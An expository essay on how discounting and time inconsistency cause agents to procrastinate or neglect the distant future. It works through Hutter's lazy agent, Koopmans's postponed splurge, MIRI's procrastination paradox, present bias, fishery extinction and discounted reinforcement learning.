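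The same thing can happen when the discount represents a real risk. Suppose an agent starts with a stake of 1 and may toss a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples the stake, and tails wipes it out and ends the game. Each toss multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so an agent that maximises them always tosses again. A plan to stop after ten tosses has expected winnings of about 58, despite a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ending with nothing. An agent that never plans to stop is certain to lose everything after finitely many tosses, so a game can be certain to end and still have no best moment to stop.

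### Charging for delay and stopping at random

A designer might instead penalize the agent for each step it waits. In Hutter's example, with a penalty of 0.01 per step, waiting is worthwhile only while the gain from one more step, 1/(k(k + 1)), is above 0.01, so the agent acts at step 10. If the prize is bounded, any constant penalty gives the agent a best moment to act, because the accumulated penalties eventually exceed whatever waiting could add. However, the penalty changes the reward function, and choosing its size may be no easier than choosing γ.

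When the prize is unbounded, a penalty for waiting can make matters worse. Suppose the prize is 2k at step k and each wait carries a penalty of 1. An agent that acts at step k has waited k − 1 times, so its net reward is 2k − (k − 1), or k + 1, which still rises with every wait. After a million waits, the agent has lost a million and collected nothing. Acting now would give it a net reward of just over a million, but acting later would give it more, so it keeps waiting and its losses keep growing.

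Acting at random avoids the endless wait without a deadline. If Hutter's agent acts with probability p at each step, its expected reward is

1 − p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

which is about 0.95 at p = 0.01 and 0.993 at p = 0.001. The agent is certain to act eventually, but it still can't reach 1, since its expected reward is an average of payoffs that all fall short of 1. Nor is any value of p the best. Given any rule for when to stop, random or not, we can construct a better one by following the same rule one step later. The only exception is a rule that never stops, and every rule that sometimes stops after the first step beats it.

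A qualification applies when prizes are unbounded. Suppose the prize is k at step k, and the agent tosses a coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, stopping at the first heads. It gets 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, as in the St Petersburg paradox. One might call this rule optimal, since no expectation exceeds infinity. But half the time the agent gets only 2, and postponing each stop until the next power of two would double the prize in every case while leaving the expected prize infinite. The expected wait is also infinite, because the prize equals the step number.

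How much the lack of a best policy matters depends mostly on whether the prize is bounded. In Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 100 gives up less than 0.011 compared with anything else it might have done. For any tolerance ε, the agent can act at the first step after 1/ε and fall short of the supremum by less than ε. The choice of ε is arbitrary, but it limits the loss. An unbounded prize allows no such limit, because for any step the agent chooses and any margin, some later step would have been better by at least that margin.

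### The indefinitely postponed splurge

The economist Tjalling Koopmans encountered this problem in 1965, in a model of how much a society should save. The society divides its output between consumption and investment, while its population grows at a constant rate λ. The criterion adds up utility per head over all future time, with weight e^(−ρt) on time t. A positive ρ is ordinary discounting, a ρ of zero treats all times alike, and a negative ρ gives later times more weight. Koopmans found that zero is the smallest ρ for which an optimal path exists.

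The sum of utility is infinite for many paths when the discount rate is zero. Koopmans therefore subtracted the utility of the golden rule, the highest level of consumption per head that the society can sustain forever, from the utility at each moment and added up the differences. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that this suffices because any sum that still diverges goes to minus infinity, so every path with a finite sum ranks above a path without one.

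The result for utility per head, which Koopmans called a "close escape for virtue", does not fully vindicate people who object to discounting future generations. It gives equal weight to periods rather than persons, so someone born into a large generation counts for less. To count everyone equally, we have to multiply utility per head by the size of the population, which grows as e^(λt). This is the same as setting ρ to −λ, and then no optimal path exists. Discounting each person's utility at a rate of at least λ restores one. With a population growing at 2% a year, a person living a century from now would then count for at most about 14% of a person living today.

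To see why the optimum disappears, suppose a society at the golden rule saves a little extra for a few years, keeps the extra capital per head intact for a while, and then consumes it in a splurge that returns it to the golden rule. Sustainable consumption is at its maximum at the golden rule, so it barely falls while capital is slightly above that level. Today's population makes the sacrifice, and everyone alive at the time of the splurge benefits. At 2% growth, delaying the splurge by a century multiplies their number by about seven and leaves the original sacrifice unchanged. A longer delay is therefore always better, and the society never splurges. Koopmans later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Mathematically, it is the same as the prize that grows faster than the discount shrinks it, with population growth in place of the 20% growth per step.

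Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future places mathematical limits on ethical principles, since a principle that seems fair may yield no best plan. A discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* objected that negative discount rates fail only when the horizon is infinite, and that if time also has no beginning, positive rates fail too, leaving only zero. The discussant thought it absurd to infer from this that people have no choice about how to weigh the present against the future. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Whether a maximum exists depends partly on how we model the ends of time, so its absence is weak evidence about what future people are worth.

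Other writers use the paradox to argue for discounting, since without discounting we would supposedly invest nearly everything and never enjoy the proceeds. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that undiscounted utilitarianism could never trap us in endless saving, whether each generation follows it successfully or merely tries to. Part of this reply is easy to accept, because endless saving yields no splurge, so a criterion that adds up utility does not recommend it. Endless saving results instead from repeatedly comparing "now" with "a little later", as the lazy agent does.

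For Rendall, the real difficulty is that we cannot foresee the end of the world. When the prize is bounded, uncertainty about the end helps, because any chance of survival that falls to zero gives Hutter's agent a best time to act. If its chance of surviving to step k is 1/k, for example, its expected reward for acting then is (k − 1)/k², which is highest at step 2. But the value of Koopmans's splurge grows with the population, so a risk of extinction gives a best time to splurge only if it reduces the chance of survival at least as fast as the population grows.

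Shiell proposes to allow only paths on which consumption never falls. Since a splurge has to end in a fall, this removes any reason to save for one, and the best remaining path rises steadily to the golden rule. Shiell also builds this requirement into the criterion, but acknowledges that more consumption is then not always better. This violates the condition, set earlier for replacement criteria, that more reward should never be worse. The idea also fails for Hutter's agent, whose single reward is always followed by zeros, because a rule against falling rewards would forbid the agent to act at any step where acting earns a reward.

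### Agents that trust their successors

"Procrastination paradox" is also the name of a problem in logic that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied in work on programs that rewrite themselves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that somebody press a button, no matter when. The agent can press it now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so the agent concludes that waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

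Unlike Hutter's example, this one has an optimum. Pressing is worth 1 at any step and never pressing is worth 0, so the agent can do no better than to press at once. By the earlier test, this is closer to a failure of learning than of the criterion, because the intended policy scores higher under the stated objective and the agent's reasoning fails to find it. The criterion still contributes, because the paradox requires an agent that is indifferent to delay and also trusts its successors too much. At γ = 0.9, waiting would be worth at most 0.9, so the agent could not conclude that waiting is as good as pressing.

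In the formal version of the problem, the agent's default action is pressing, and it departs from this only if it proves that the alternative does at least as well. To approve waiting, it has to rely on proofs by the next version of itself, so Fallenstein and Soares add an axiom that whatever the next version proves is true. If both versions use the same theory, the theory now implies its own soundness, and therefore its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that waiting is as good as pressing.

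Without the axiom, an agent that relies on standard set theory cannot approve waiting, so it presses the button. But this general argument doesn't let it approve obviously harmless changes to its own code either. This is called the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which strengthens Gödel's. Fallenstein and Soares regard the obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to either problem must not bring back the other. They also report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

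Giving each version a different theory avoids the inconsistency but not the procrastination. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which are number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a theory can prove that somebody presses the button at some step, because in its models that step may be one of the extra numbers, which no agent ever reaches.

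One reply is that the agent's argument is an induction without a base case. Each version reasons that "this version or a later one will press", but the argument doesn't show that the chain of versions ends. If the relation between versions is well-founded, so that no chain of successors can go on forever, then some version has to press. A finite universe would ensure this, as would a counter that starts at 1,000, drops by one with each delay and forces the agent to press at zero. One of the partial solutions in Fallenstein and Soares has this form. It uses a hierarchy of theories in which each theory can justify trust only in those below it, so an agent that starts at level seven can justify at most seven rewrites.

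The reply identifies the error correctly, but it limits how often an agent may improve itself. It also works better for the button than for Hutter's prize. When pressing the button is always worth 1, any starting number for the counter is equally good, but for Hutter's agent a larger number is always better.

Fallenstein and Soares find a second partial solution more promising. It uses an infinite series of sound theories, each of which trusts the next only about claims of the form "at every time, X holds", where a computation can check each instance. "The AI does not destroy the world" has this form, while "somebody eventually presses the button" does not. Discounting also helps here, because the rewards after time t can add no more than the remaining discount weight. A comparison of two discounted totals can therefore be restated as a claim about every finite time, which lets an agent that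 discounts approve rewrites indefinitely. According to *Vingean Reflection*, some other designs, including one called parametric polymorphism, also escape the paradox.

### Waiting for someone else to do the work

Delay can also be the best policy when there is a deadline and some policy attains the maximum. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies "labour games", in which a group of agents must complete U units of work within T steps, where U is less than T. At each step, every agent either idles, with no penalty, or does one unit of work and takes a small penalty. If the group misses the deadline, each agent takes a larger penalty. An agent's labour capacity is its penalty for failure divided by its penalty for one unit of work. If these are 10 and 1, the capacity is 10, and the agent would rather do up to ten units of work than let the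 task fail.

An agent that is certain to be alone has no reason to prefer one step to another, since the work takes the same effort at any step. If others may be present, it prefers to delay, because each idle step gives somebody else a chance to contribute. The main result is that an agent whose capacity is at least U, and which doesn't know the others' incentives, will always finish at the last possible moment, which the paper calls critical completion. With five units to do in twenty steps, the agent idles for fifteen steps and works for five. If someone else does two units while it waits, it idles until only three steps remain. An agent with a capacity below U does nothing, because it would rather fail than do all the work and has no assurance of help.

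Schiavone and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning agents on such a game, two with capacities above U and two with capacities below it. The agents quickly learned to finish at the deadline. The two more capable agents did about half the work each, and the others did very little. When the researchers cut the cost of each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the less capable agents contributed more. With the cost this low, an agent can do the first unit to signal that it is willing to work, which can make it worthwhile for others to join in.

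Waiting until the last moment is optimal only because work never fails in the model. If each unit had a 1% chance of failing, an agent that left exactly five steps for five units would miss the deadline about 4.9% of the time. One spare step would reduce this to about 0.15%. With a penalty of 10 for missing the deadline, that reduction is worth nearly half a unit of work. Real agents with unreliable tools should therefore start somewhat earlier, unless help is very likely to arrive during the spare step.

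The paper adds that without a hard deadline the agents would procrastinate forever. This is optimal in the model because the penalty applies only at the deadline, so without one an agent that never works never receives any negative reward. Discounting would strengthen the case for delay, since the negative reward for working counts for less the later the agent works. The reward function itself has to change, for instance by adding a penalty for every step the task remains unfinished.

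## Postponing because today's plan is revised tomorrow

Hutter's lazy agent never acts because no moment to act is best. An agent that has a best plan at every moment can also put something off forever, if that plan is always to start tomorrow. The cause is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is no longer best tomorrow, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

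Pitis gave an example in 2023 and named it the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either works or plays, and it has a separate objective for each activity. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals and follows the plan with the highest sum.

| Plan | From play | From work | Sum |
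|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is the best of all possible plans, not just of these four. Since the choice on one day doesn't affect the options on another, we can check each day separately. Playing today adds 0.5 and working today adds 0.3. As valued today, playing tomorrow adds 0.25 and working tomorrow adds 0.27. Work stays ahead on every later day.

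So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, it again compares 0.5 with 0.3, and playing "just once" is again the best plan. It plays every day and ends up with 1.00, the lowest value in the table. (Working on the first day and playing ever after would be worse still, at 0.80.)

The failure comes from adding objectives with different discount factors, which makes the rate at which the agent trades one for the other depend on the delay. Seen from today, a unit of reward from tomorrow's work counts 1.8 times as much as a unit from tomorrow's play (0.9 divided by 0.5), but once tomorrow arrives, the two count equally. An agent with only one of the objectives would keep to its plan. So would an agent with both if they had the same discount factor, although it would plan to play forever, since play's reward of 0.5 exceeds work's 0.3 on every date.

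### Why the agent needs a memory

Pitis proved that no other way of combining such objectives avoids the problem, as long as the combined preferences meet four conditions:

- The agent ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- If a plan is better for one objective and worse for none, the agent prefers it (unanimity).
- The agent still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out (dynamic consistency).
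- Its ranking depends only on the present state and what can follow from it, and not on the past.

When the objectives have different discount factors, no ranking meets all four.

An agent that satisfies expected utility and unanimity must maximise a weighted sum of its objectives, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. In the work-and-play example, suppose the two objectives have equal weight today. To agree with today's plan, tomorrow's agent must give work 1.8 times the weight of play. But tomorrow's state is the same as today's, so an agent that ignores the past must weight them equally again, and it revises the plan.

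Each solution requires dropping a condition or an assumption. An agent that replans every day is dynamically inconsistent, and it procrastinates. Ignoring one objective altogether violates unanimity. Imposing a common discount factor means no longer assuming that the objectives value time differently, and in this example it would make endless play the intended result. Pitis instead drops the condition that the past doesn't matter.

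In this repair, the agent also keeps a current weight for each objective and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor after every step. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values the agent gave them the day before, so it works from then on and gets the full 3.20. If the discount factors depend on what the agent does, the weights also depend on its past choices. The repair leaves the rewards of 0.5 and 0.3 unchanged, so the failure is criterion-induced in the extended sense used for the infinite total.

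One drawback is that agents with different histories may act differently in the same situation, and an agent that loses its memory every night will procrastinate again. The less patient objective also loses its influence. After ten days, work has about 357 times the weight of play. That may suit a single person who wants to get work done, but it looks unfair if the objectives belong to different people, or if new people with short horizons keep arriving. Pitis proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", which gives up some dynamic consistency for fairness between generations.

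### Moving planning windows

A single objective can produce the same failure if the agent's planning window moves forward with each step. The agent plans to maximise its total reward over the next h steps, takes one step, and plans again. Hutter notes that chess programs often cut off their search this way and add an estimate of the position's value at the end of the window.

In the lazy agent's problem, acting for the first time at step k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k. Suppose the agent plans over a two-step window. At step 10, acting at once gives 0.900 and waiting one step before acting gives 0.909, so the agent waits. At step 11, it compares 0.909 with 0.917 and waits again. At every step, its optimal plan is to wait one step and then act, but it drops that plan at the next step, so it never acts and receives 0.

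A longer window does not help, because an agent with h = 1,000 always plans to act 999 steps later. The most short-sighted agent, with h = 1, does better. At step 1 both options give a reward of 0, and we assume it breaks the tie by waiting. At step 2 it sees no benefit in waiting, so it acts and gets 0.5. A deadline at a fixed date, like the finite lifetimes considered earlier, also prevents endless postponement, because the end of the window no longer moves back with each step.

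*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a nearly identical case as an example of the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can cause. It adds that serious trouble seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way. This is somewhat reassuring for chess, but less so for tasks in which preparation always improves the result a little.

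### Why a fixed discount factor keeps plans stable

Under ordinary discounting, an agent at step k gives a reward at step t the weight γ^(t − k), which equals γ^t divided by γ^k. The divisor is the same for every future reward. As the agent moves forward, all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a criterion that weights rewards by date is time-consistent exactly when, at each step, its weights on the remaining dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. A two-step window fails because it gives step 3 no weight at step 1 but full weight at step 2. If the weights depend only on the delay, each further step of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion, so only geometric discounting qualifies. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*,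 had already shown this for continuous time. In his example, a person deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 would make the same decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years had not changed.

The discount factor must also stay fixed. If a designer makes the lazy agent more patient with age by setting γ to 1 − 1/(k + 1)² at step k (0.75, 0.89, 0.94 and so on), the agent always waits. As before, waiting is better as long as k² is below 1/(1 − γ), which is now (k + 1)².

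Small departures from consistency do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as judged at the start, by the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next (plus a small remainder). Rounding errors therefore do little harm, and neither does cutting off a discounted sum far enough ahead. The bound gives no such assurance for an undiscounted window, because a date's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when it enters the window, however long the window is. If the agent with the two-step window also discounts at γ = 0.9, it acts at step 4, just as it would without a window.

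Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ × delay), where a larger κ means less patience. The weight falls steeply over the first few steps and more gently later, so the criterion is time-inconsistent. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested it in a simulation where an agent could collect a reward of 4 at any step or make six moves in a row for a reward of 1,000. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and then set off for the 1,000, so it never set off. It earned 792 over 200 steps, while an agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000.

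The run shows the pattern clearly, but hyperbolic discounting may not fully explain it. Under the stated formula with κ = 1.8, setting off for the 1,000 immediately is worth about 100 and taking the 4 first is worth about 89, so an exact planner would have set off immediately. The agent was also short-sighted at lower values of κ and far-sighted at higher ones, the reverse of what the formula implies. Its planner estimated values by random sampling, which may have distorted its choices. A planner that followed the formula and looked ten steps ahead would delay endlessly in the same way at κ = 10, where taking the 4 first is worth 20.5 and setting off immediately is worth 19.8.

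Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions under geometric discounting at any γ from 0.1 to 1. But at γ of 0.4 or less, the agent also took the 4 every time and earned the same 792. It wasn't procrastinating, because it never planned to do anything else. A consistent agent can therefore lose as much as an inconsistent one.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Economists study time inconsistency mainly because people show it. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, model this as present bias, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by a number β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. This model implies Strotz's "mañana effect", in which people keep putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow.

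Such a person's behaviour depends on whether they foresee their own changes of mind. A naive person believes they will follow today's plan, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts that they may not. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β = 1/2, the naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5, or 2.5, next week, and waits. The next two comparisons, 5 against 4 and 8 against 6.5, also favour waiting. The naive person therefore writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

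The sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would wait in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would mean missing the film worth 13, which feels like a loss of 6.5. Writing the report in week 2 means a loss of only 5, so they will do it then. Knowing this, they can safely put it off in week 1. A person with no present bias would write it in week 1.

Even a slight bias can greatly harm a naive person. Suppose a task takes 0.5% more effort each day and β is 0.99. Doing it tomorrow always seems about 0.5% easier than doing it today, so the person keeps waiting, and after a year the task takes about six times as much effort.

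Foresight can also backfire when the reward is immediate. If the same person instead has a ticket for just one of the four films and is naive, they give in at week 3 and see the film worth 8. If they are sophisticated, they know they would give in at week 3, so holding out in week 2 is pointless. That makes holding out in week 1 pointless too, so they see the film worth 3.

The same distinction applies to artificial agents. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that when preferences change over time, it is ambiguous which of two policies is better, so a designer has to decide what it means for an agent to use a non-exponential discount. A naive agent simply replans at every step. A sophisticated one treats its later selves as other players in a game and chooses its best response to what they will do. Lattimore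 and Hutter prove that a stable policy of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. Their version of the two-step window, where the prizes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, has two such policies, one that would act only at odd steps and one that would act only at even steps. They earn 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, which is much better than nothing. However, the agent needs to know how its discount weights will change, and its successive selves must settle on the same policy.

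Sophistication alone does not solve the Procrastinator's Peril. If later selves ignore the past, playing today is worth 0.2 more than working, whatever those selves do, so every self plays. But suppose each self works if all earlier selves have worked, and plays otherwise. Working is then worth 3.00 and playing 1.00, so each self has a reason to work.

Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a professor who keeps putting off a book review that will take several days. Causal decision theory, which values an act only for what it brings about, favours putting it off, because one day's work doesn't affect whether the professor's later selves will finish. Evidential decision theory also treats the act as evidence of what similar selves will do. In effect, it compares always working with never working, and recommends starting the review.

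Whichever theory is right, the professor could bet a colleague on finishing an overdue task by a certain hour. Strotz calls this precommitment, in which today's self restricts or penalises the choices of later selves. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the first day's agent would give up as much as 2.20, the difference between 3.20 and 1.00, to bind its successors to its plan. Strotz suggests that people don't precommit more often because their tastes and opportunities may change, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

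## How discounting trades away the distant future

A fixed discount factor gives Hutter's lazy agent a best time to act and keeps an agent's plans stable from one step to the next. But it also causes horizon neglect. Because the weights on future rewards shrink geometrically, an optimal agent may accept a small gain now in exchange for a loss that starts late and never ends.

### The weight of late steps

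With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. The steps after the first h contribute γ^h/(1 − γ), so their share of the total weight is γ^h.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon in steps | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Share of the weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 44 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 90 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | 0.00004 |
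| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 46,049 | 0.90 |

Suppose an action brings an immediate gain but lowers the reward by 1 at every step from step 1,000 onwards. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.0043. An optimal agent therefore takes the action for any immediate gain above about 0.0043. For a gain of 1, it would accept a permanent loss of up to about 232 per step. Limit-average reward has the opposite fault, because it counts the permanent loss in full and ignores the immediate gain.

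The loss's present value is very sensitive to the delay and to γ. If the loss starts 229 steps later, it falls to a tenth. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it rises to about 368, or 85,000 times as much. The loss can also be soon by human standards, since an agent that takes ten steps a second reaches step 1,000 in 100 seconds.

If the agent can still prevent the damage at step 999 by giving up 50 units of reward, it will, because the discounted loss is by then 99. Taking the gain first and repairing the damage later may even be sensible. Horizon neglect does lasting harm when the damage becomes irreversible, or would take too much reward to repair, while discounting still makes the loss look very small.

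The shrinking weights also make discounted problems easier to solve. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if no reward exceeds r_max, rewards after the first h steps add at most γ^h·r_max/(1 − γ), so a planner can stop looking ahead once this bound falls below the error tolerance. With rewards of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.0043 and γ = 0.99, it can stop at step 1,000, just before the permanent loss begins.

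### Harvesting a stock to nothing

A fishery is a less artificial example. Suppose it has 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agent leaves grows by 5% per period. The agent can take 4.76 tonnes each period forever, since the remaining 95.24 tonnes grow back to 100. Or it can take all 100 tonnes now. At γ = 0.95, the sustainable harvest is worth 4.76/0.05, or 95.2 tonnes, so the agent takes everything now. It gains an extra 95.24 tonnes in the first period and gives up 4.76 tonnes in every later one. After 20 more periods it has given up as much as it gained, and it keeps losing 4.76 tonnes every period after that.

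In general, if a stock grows by a factor g per period, a unit left alone becomes g units next period, which are worth γg today. The agent fails in one of two ways, depending on whether γg is below or above 1. When γg is below 1, the agent does better to harvest the unit now, and the same holds for every other unit, so nothing survives. When γg is above 1, waiting is always better, so the agent never harvests, as with the prize that grew faster than discounting shrank it. At 5% growth, the threshold is γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

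Real populations usually avoid both extremes because their growth slows as they become crowded. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about timing across biology, economics and machine learning, gives the condition for harvesting such a population optimally. If each unit harvested is worth the same, the optimal policy is to harvest until the last unit left behind would grow by a factor of exactly 1/γ, which is growth of 5.3% at γ = 0.95. A species that grows by 30% when it is scarce therefore survives the harvest, while one that never grows by more than 5% is wiped out.

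In 1973 Colin Clark applied this reasoning to fisheries and whaling, and showed that a single private owner could find extinction profitable. People had usually blamed overexploitation on open access, which also gives no one a reason to spare an animal that a rival will catch. Clark assumed that the owner maximises the discounted value of profits, sells at a fixed price, and can make a profit even on the last animals. Extinction is then optimal if the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum growth rate. For whales that multiply by at most 5% a year, the discount rate would have to be above 10%, which corresponds to an annual γ below about 0.905.

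The factor of two arises because animals cost more to catch as they become scarce. An animal left in the sea therefore benefits the owner in two ways, by reproducing and by making the others cheaper to catch. If the cost of catching rises ever more steeply as the stock shrinks, each benefit gives a return of at most the maximum growth rate. If catching the last animals costs more than they sell for, the owner stops before extinction, whatever the discount rate.

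Clark's model also assumes that each extra animal caught on a given day is worth as much as the one before. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop this assumption and find that a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, finds that if a species cannot recover below some minimum population and its stock starts small enough, harvesting it to extinction is optimal at any discount rate. Extinction in this case doesn't meet the test for a criterion-induced failure, because the policy remains optimal when γ is raised.

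*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (Camacho, Ruan and Zou, 2025) obtains a similar result for a whole economy. Output is a fixed multiple of capital, which wears out at a constant rate and cannot exceed some physical maximum. A planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise discounted utility.

Suppose a year's output is 10% of capital, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the parameter that governs how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal is 0.5. The economy can then consume 5% of its capital each year without shrinking. If the planner discounts at less than 5% a year, it builds capital to the maximum and keeps it there. At a discount rate of 6%, it starts by consuming 7% of capital a year, and the economy shrinks by 2% a year, leaving 14% of the original capital after a century. Above 7.5%, it invests nothing, and less than 1%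 is left after a century.

A planner can discount the future and still build as much as possible for it. The decline begins when the discount rate exceeds the return on waiting, that is, when γg < 1. The physical limit on capital doesn't cause the decline, since an economy using up its capital never reaches that limit.

### What the discount stands for

Accepting the permanent loss for a gain of 0.01 is correct if the process really does have a 1% chance of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, because it then has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching step 1,000. *Why wait?* notes that biologists who study how organisms divide their effort over a lifetime discount for the same reason.

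This defence implies an average lifetime of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten seconds at γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second. A designer who expects a robot to work for years can't justify γ = 0.99 by the risk that it will stop. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ may misrepresent the risk if that risk depends on the agent's state or actions. An agent whose actions can raise its chance of being shut down needs a model of that risk.

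*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) proposes a discount factor that can differ for every transition between states. A factor of 0 marks the end of a task, and values between 0 and 1 mark partial endings. In the paper's example, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination on a grid. Every move carries a penalty, and turns add a further penalty, which is larger with the passenger on board. With a discount factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi approaches the passenger from a direction that saves turns later, for a total reward of −7.7. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, it ignores the later turns and gets −8.

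White also tried a discount factor of 0 for the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board. The taxi then kept leaving the pickup point and coming straight back. Each return cut off all future penalties, so going back looked better than driving to the destination, and the taxi never delivered the passenger. The rewards were the same in all three versions, so this failure is criterion-induced.

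γ can also represent an interest rate. If the owner of the fishery can invest money at 10% per period, selling all the fish for 100 and investing the proceeds earns 10 per period forever, more than twice the sustainable harvest. The owner gives up the fish but not the long-run income. This argument requires a reward that the agent can save and reinvest. A reinforcement-learning agent usually can't do that with its reward, so if its designer cares about fish caught over the long run, harvesting everything is simply a loss. (Even when the owner does gain, other people may still want the fish to survive.)

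If γ represents neither a risk nor an interest rate, the designer can raise it. In any given finite environment, a γ close enough to 1 removes the conflict with the long-run average (a later section considers how close). In the earlier example, the agent is offered a gain of 1 in exchange for a permanent loss of 1 per step from step 1,000. It refuses if γ is above about 0.995. If the loss starts at step 10,000 instead, γ has to be above about 0.9993. For any fixed γ, the agent will accept if the loss starts late enough.

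Raising γ part of the way can even make the choice worse. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted value of the right branch is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.2 the agent correctly goes left, but at γ = 0.5 the 50 counts as 25 and the penalty as only 12.5, so the agent goes right and ends up with an undiscounted total of 0.

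### Is there an objective at all?

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more fundamental objection, which concerns agents that run indefinitely and use function approximation. These agents compute their actions with a formula, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, so they can't choose an action separately for every state.

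By the usual definition, a policy is optimal under discounting if its value from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. A finite Markov decision process always has such a policy when the agent can choose freely in each state. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, the best from one state may not be the best from another.

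For example, suppose an agent moves at random between two rooms, whatever it does, spending two thirds of its time in room X and one third in room Y. At each step it leaves X with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.2. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action b does the reverse. The agent's formula can't distinguish the rooms, so it must behave in the same way in both. At γ = 0.9, the values are as follows:

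| Policy | Discounted value from X | Discounted value from Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 7.57 | 4.86 | 2/3 |
| Always b | 2.43 | 5.14 | 1/3 |

Always choosing a is better from room X, and always choosing b is better from room Y. Mixing the actions at random gives values in between, so no available policy is best from both. The average reward still ranks the policies.

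A designer could instead combine the discounted values into one number by weighting the rooms. One natural choice is to weight each room by the share of time the agent spends in it. For policy a this gives (2/3)·7.57 + (1/3)·4.86, or 6.67, which is exactly ten times the policy's average reward. The same relation holds for any γ below 1:

average discounted value = average reward/(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose the agent's starting state is drawn according to these long-run shares. The same shares then apply at every later step, so the expected reward at each step is the average reward, r. The expected discounted total is r + γr + γ²r + …, or r/(1 − γ). *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) derives this relation line by line. The relation implies that the policy with the highest average discounted value also has the highest average reward,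 even at γ = 0.

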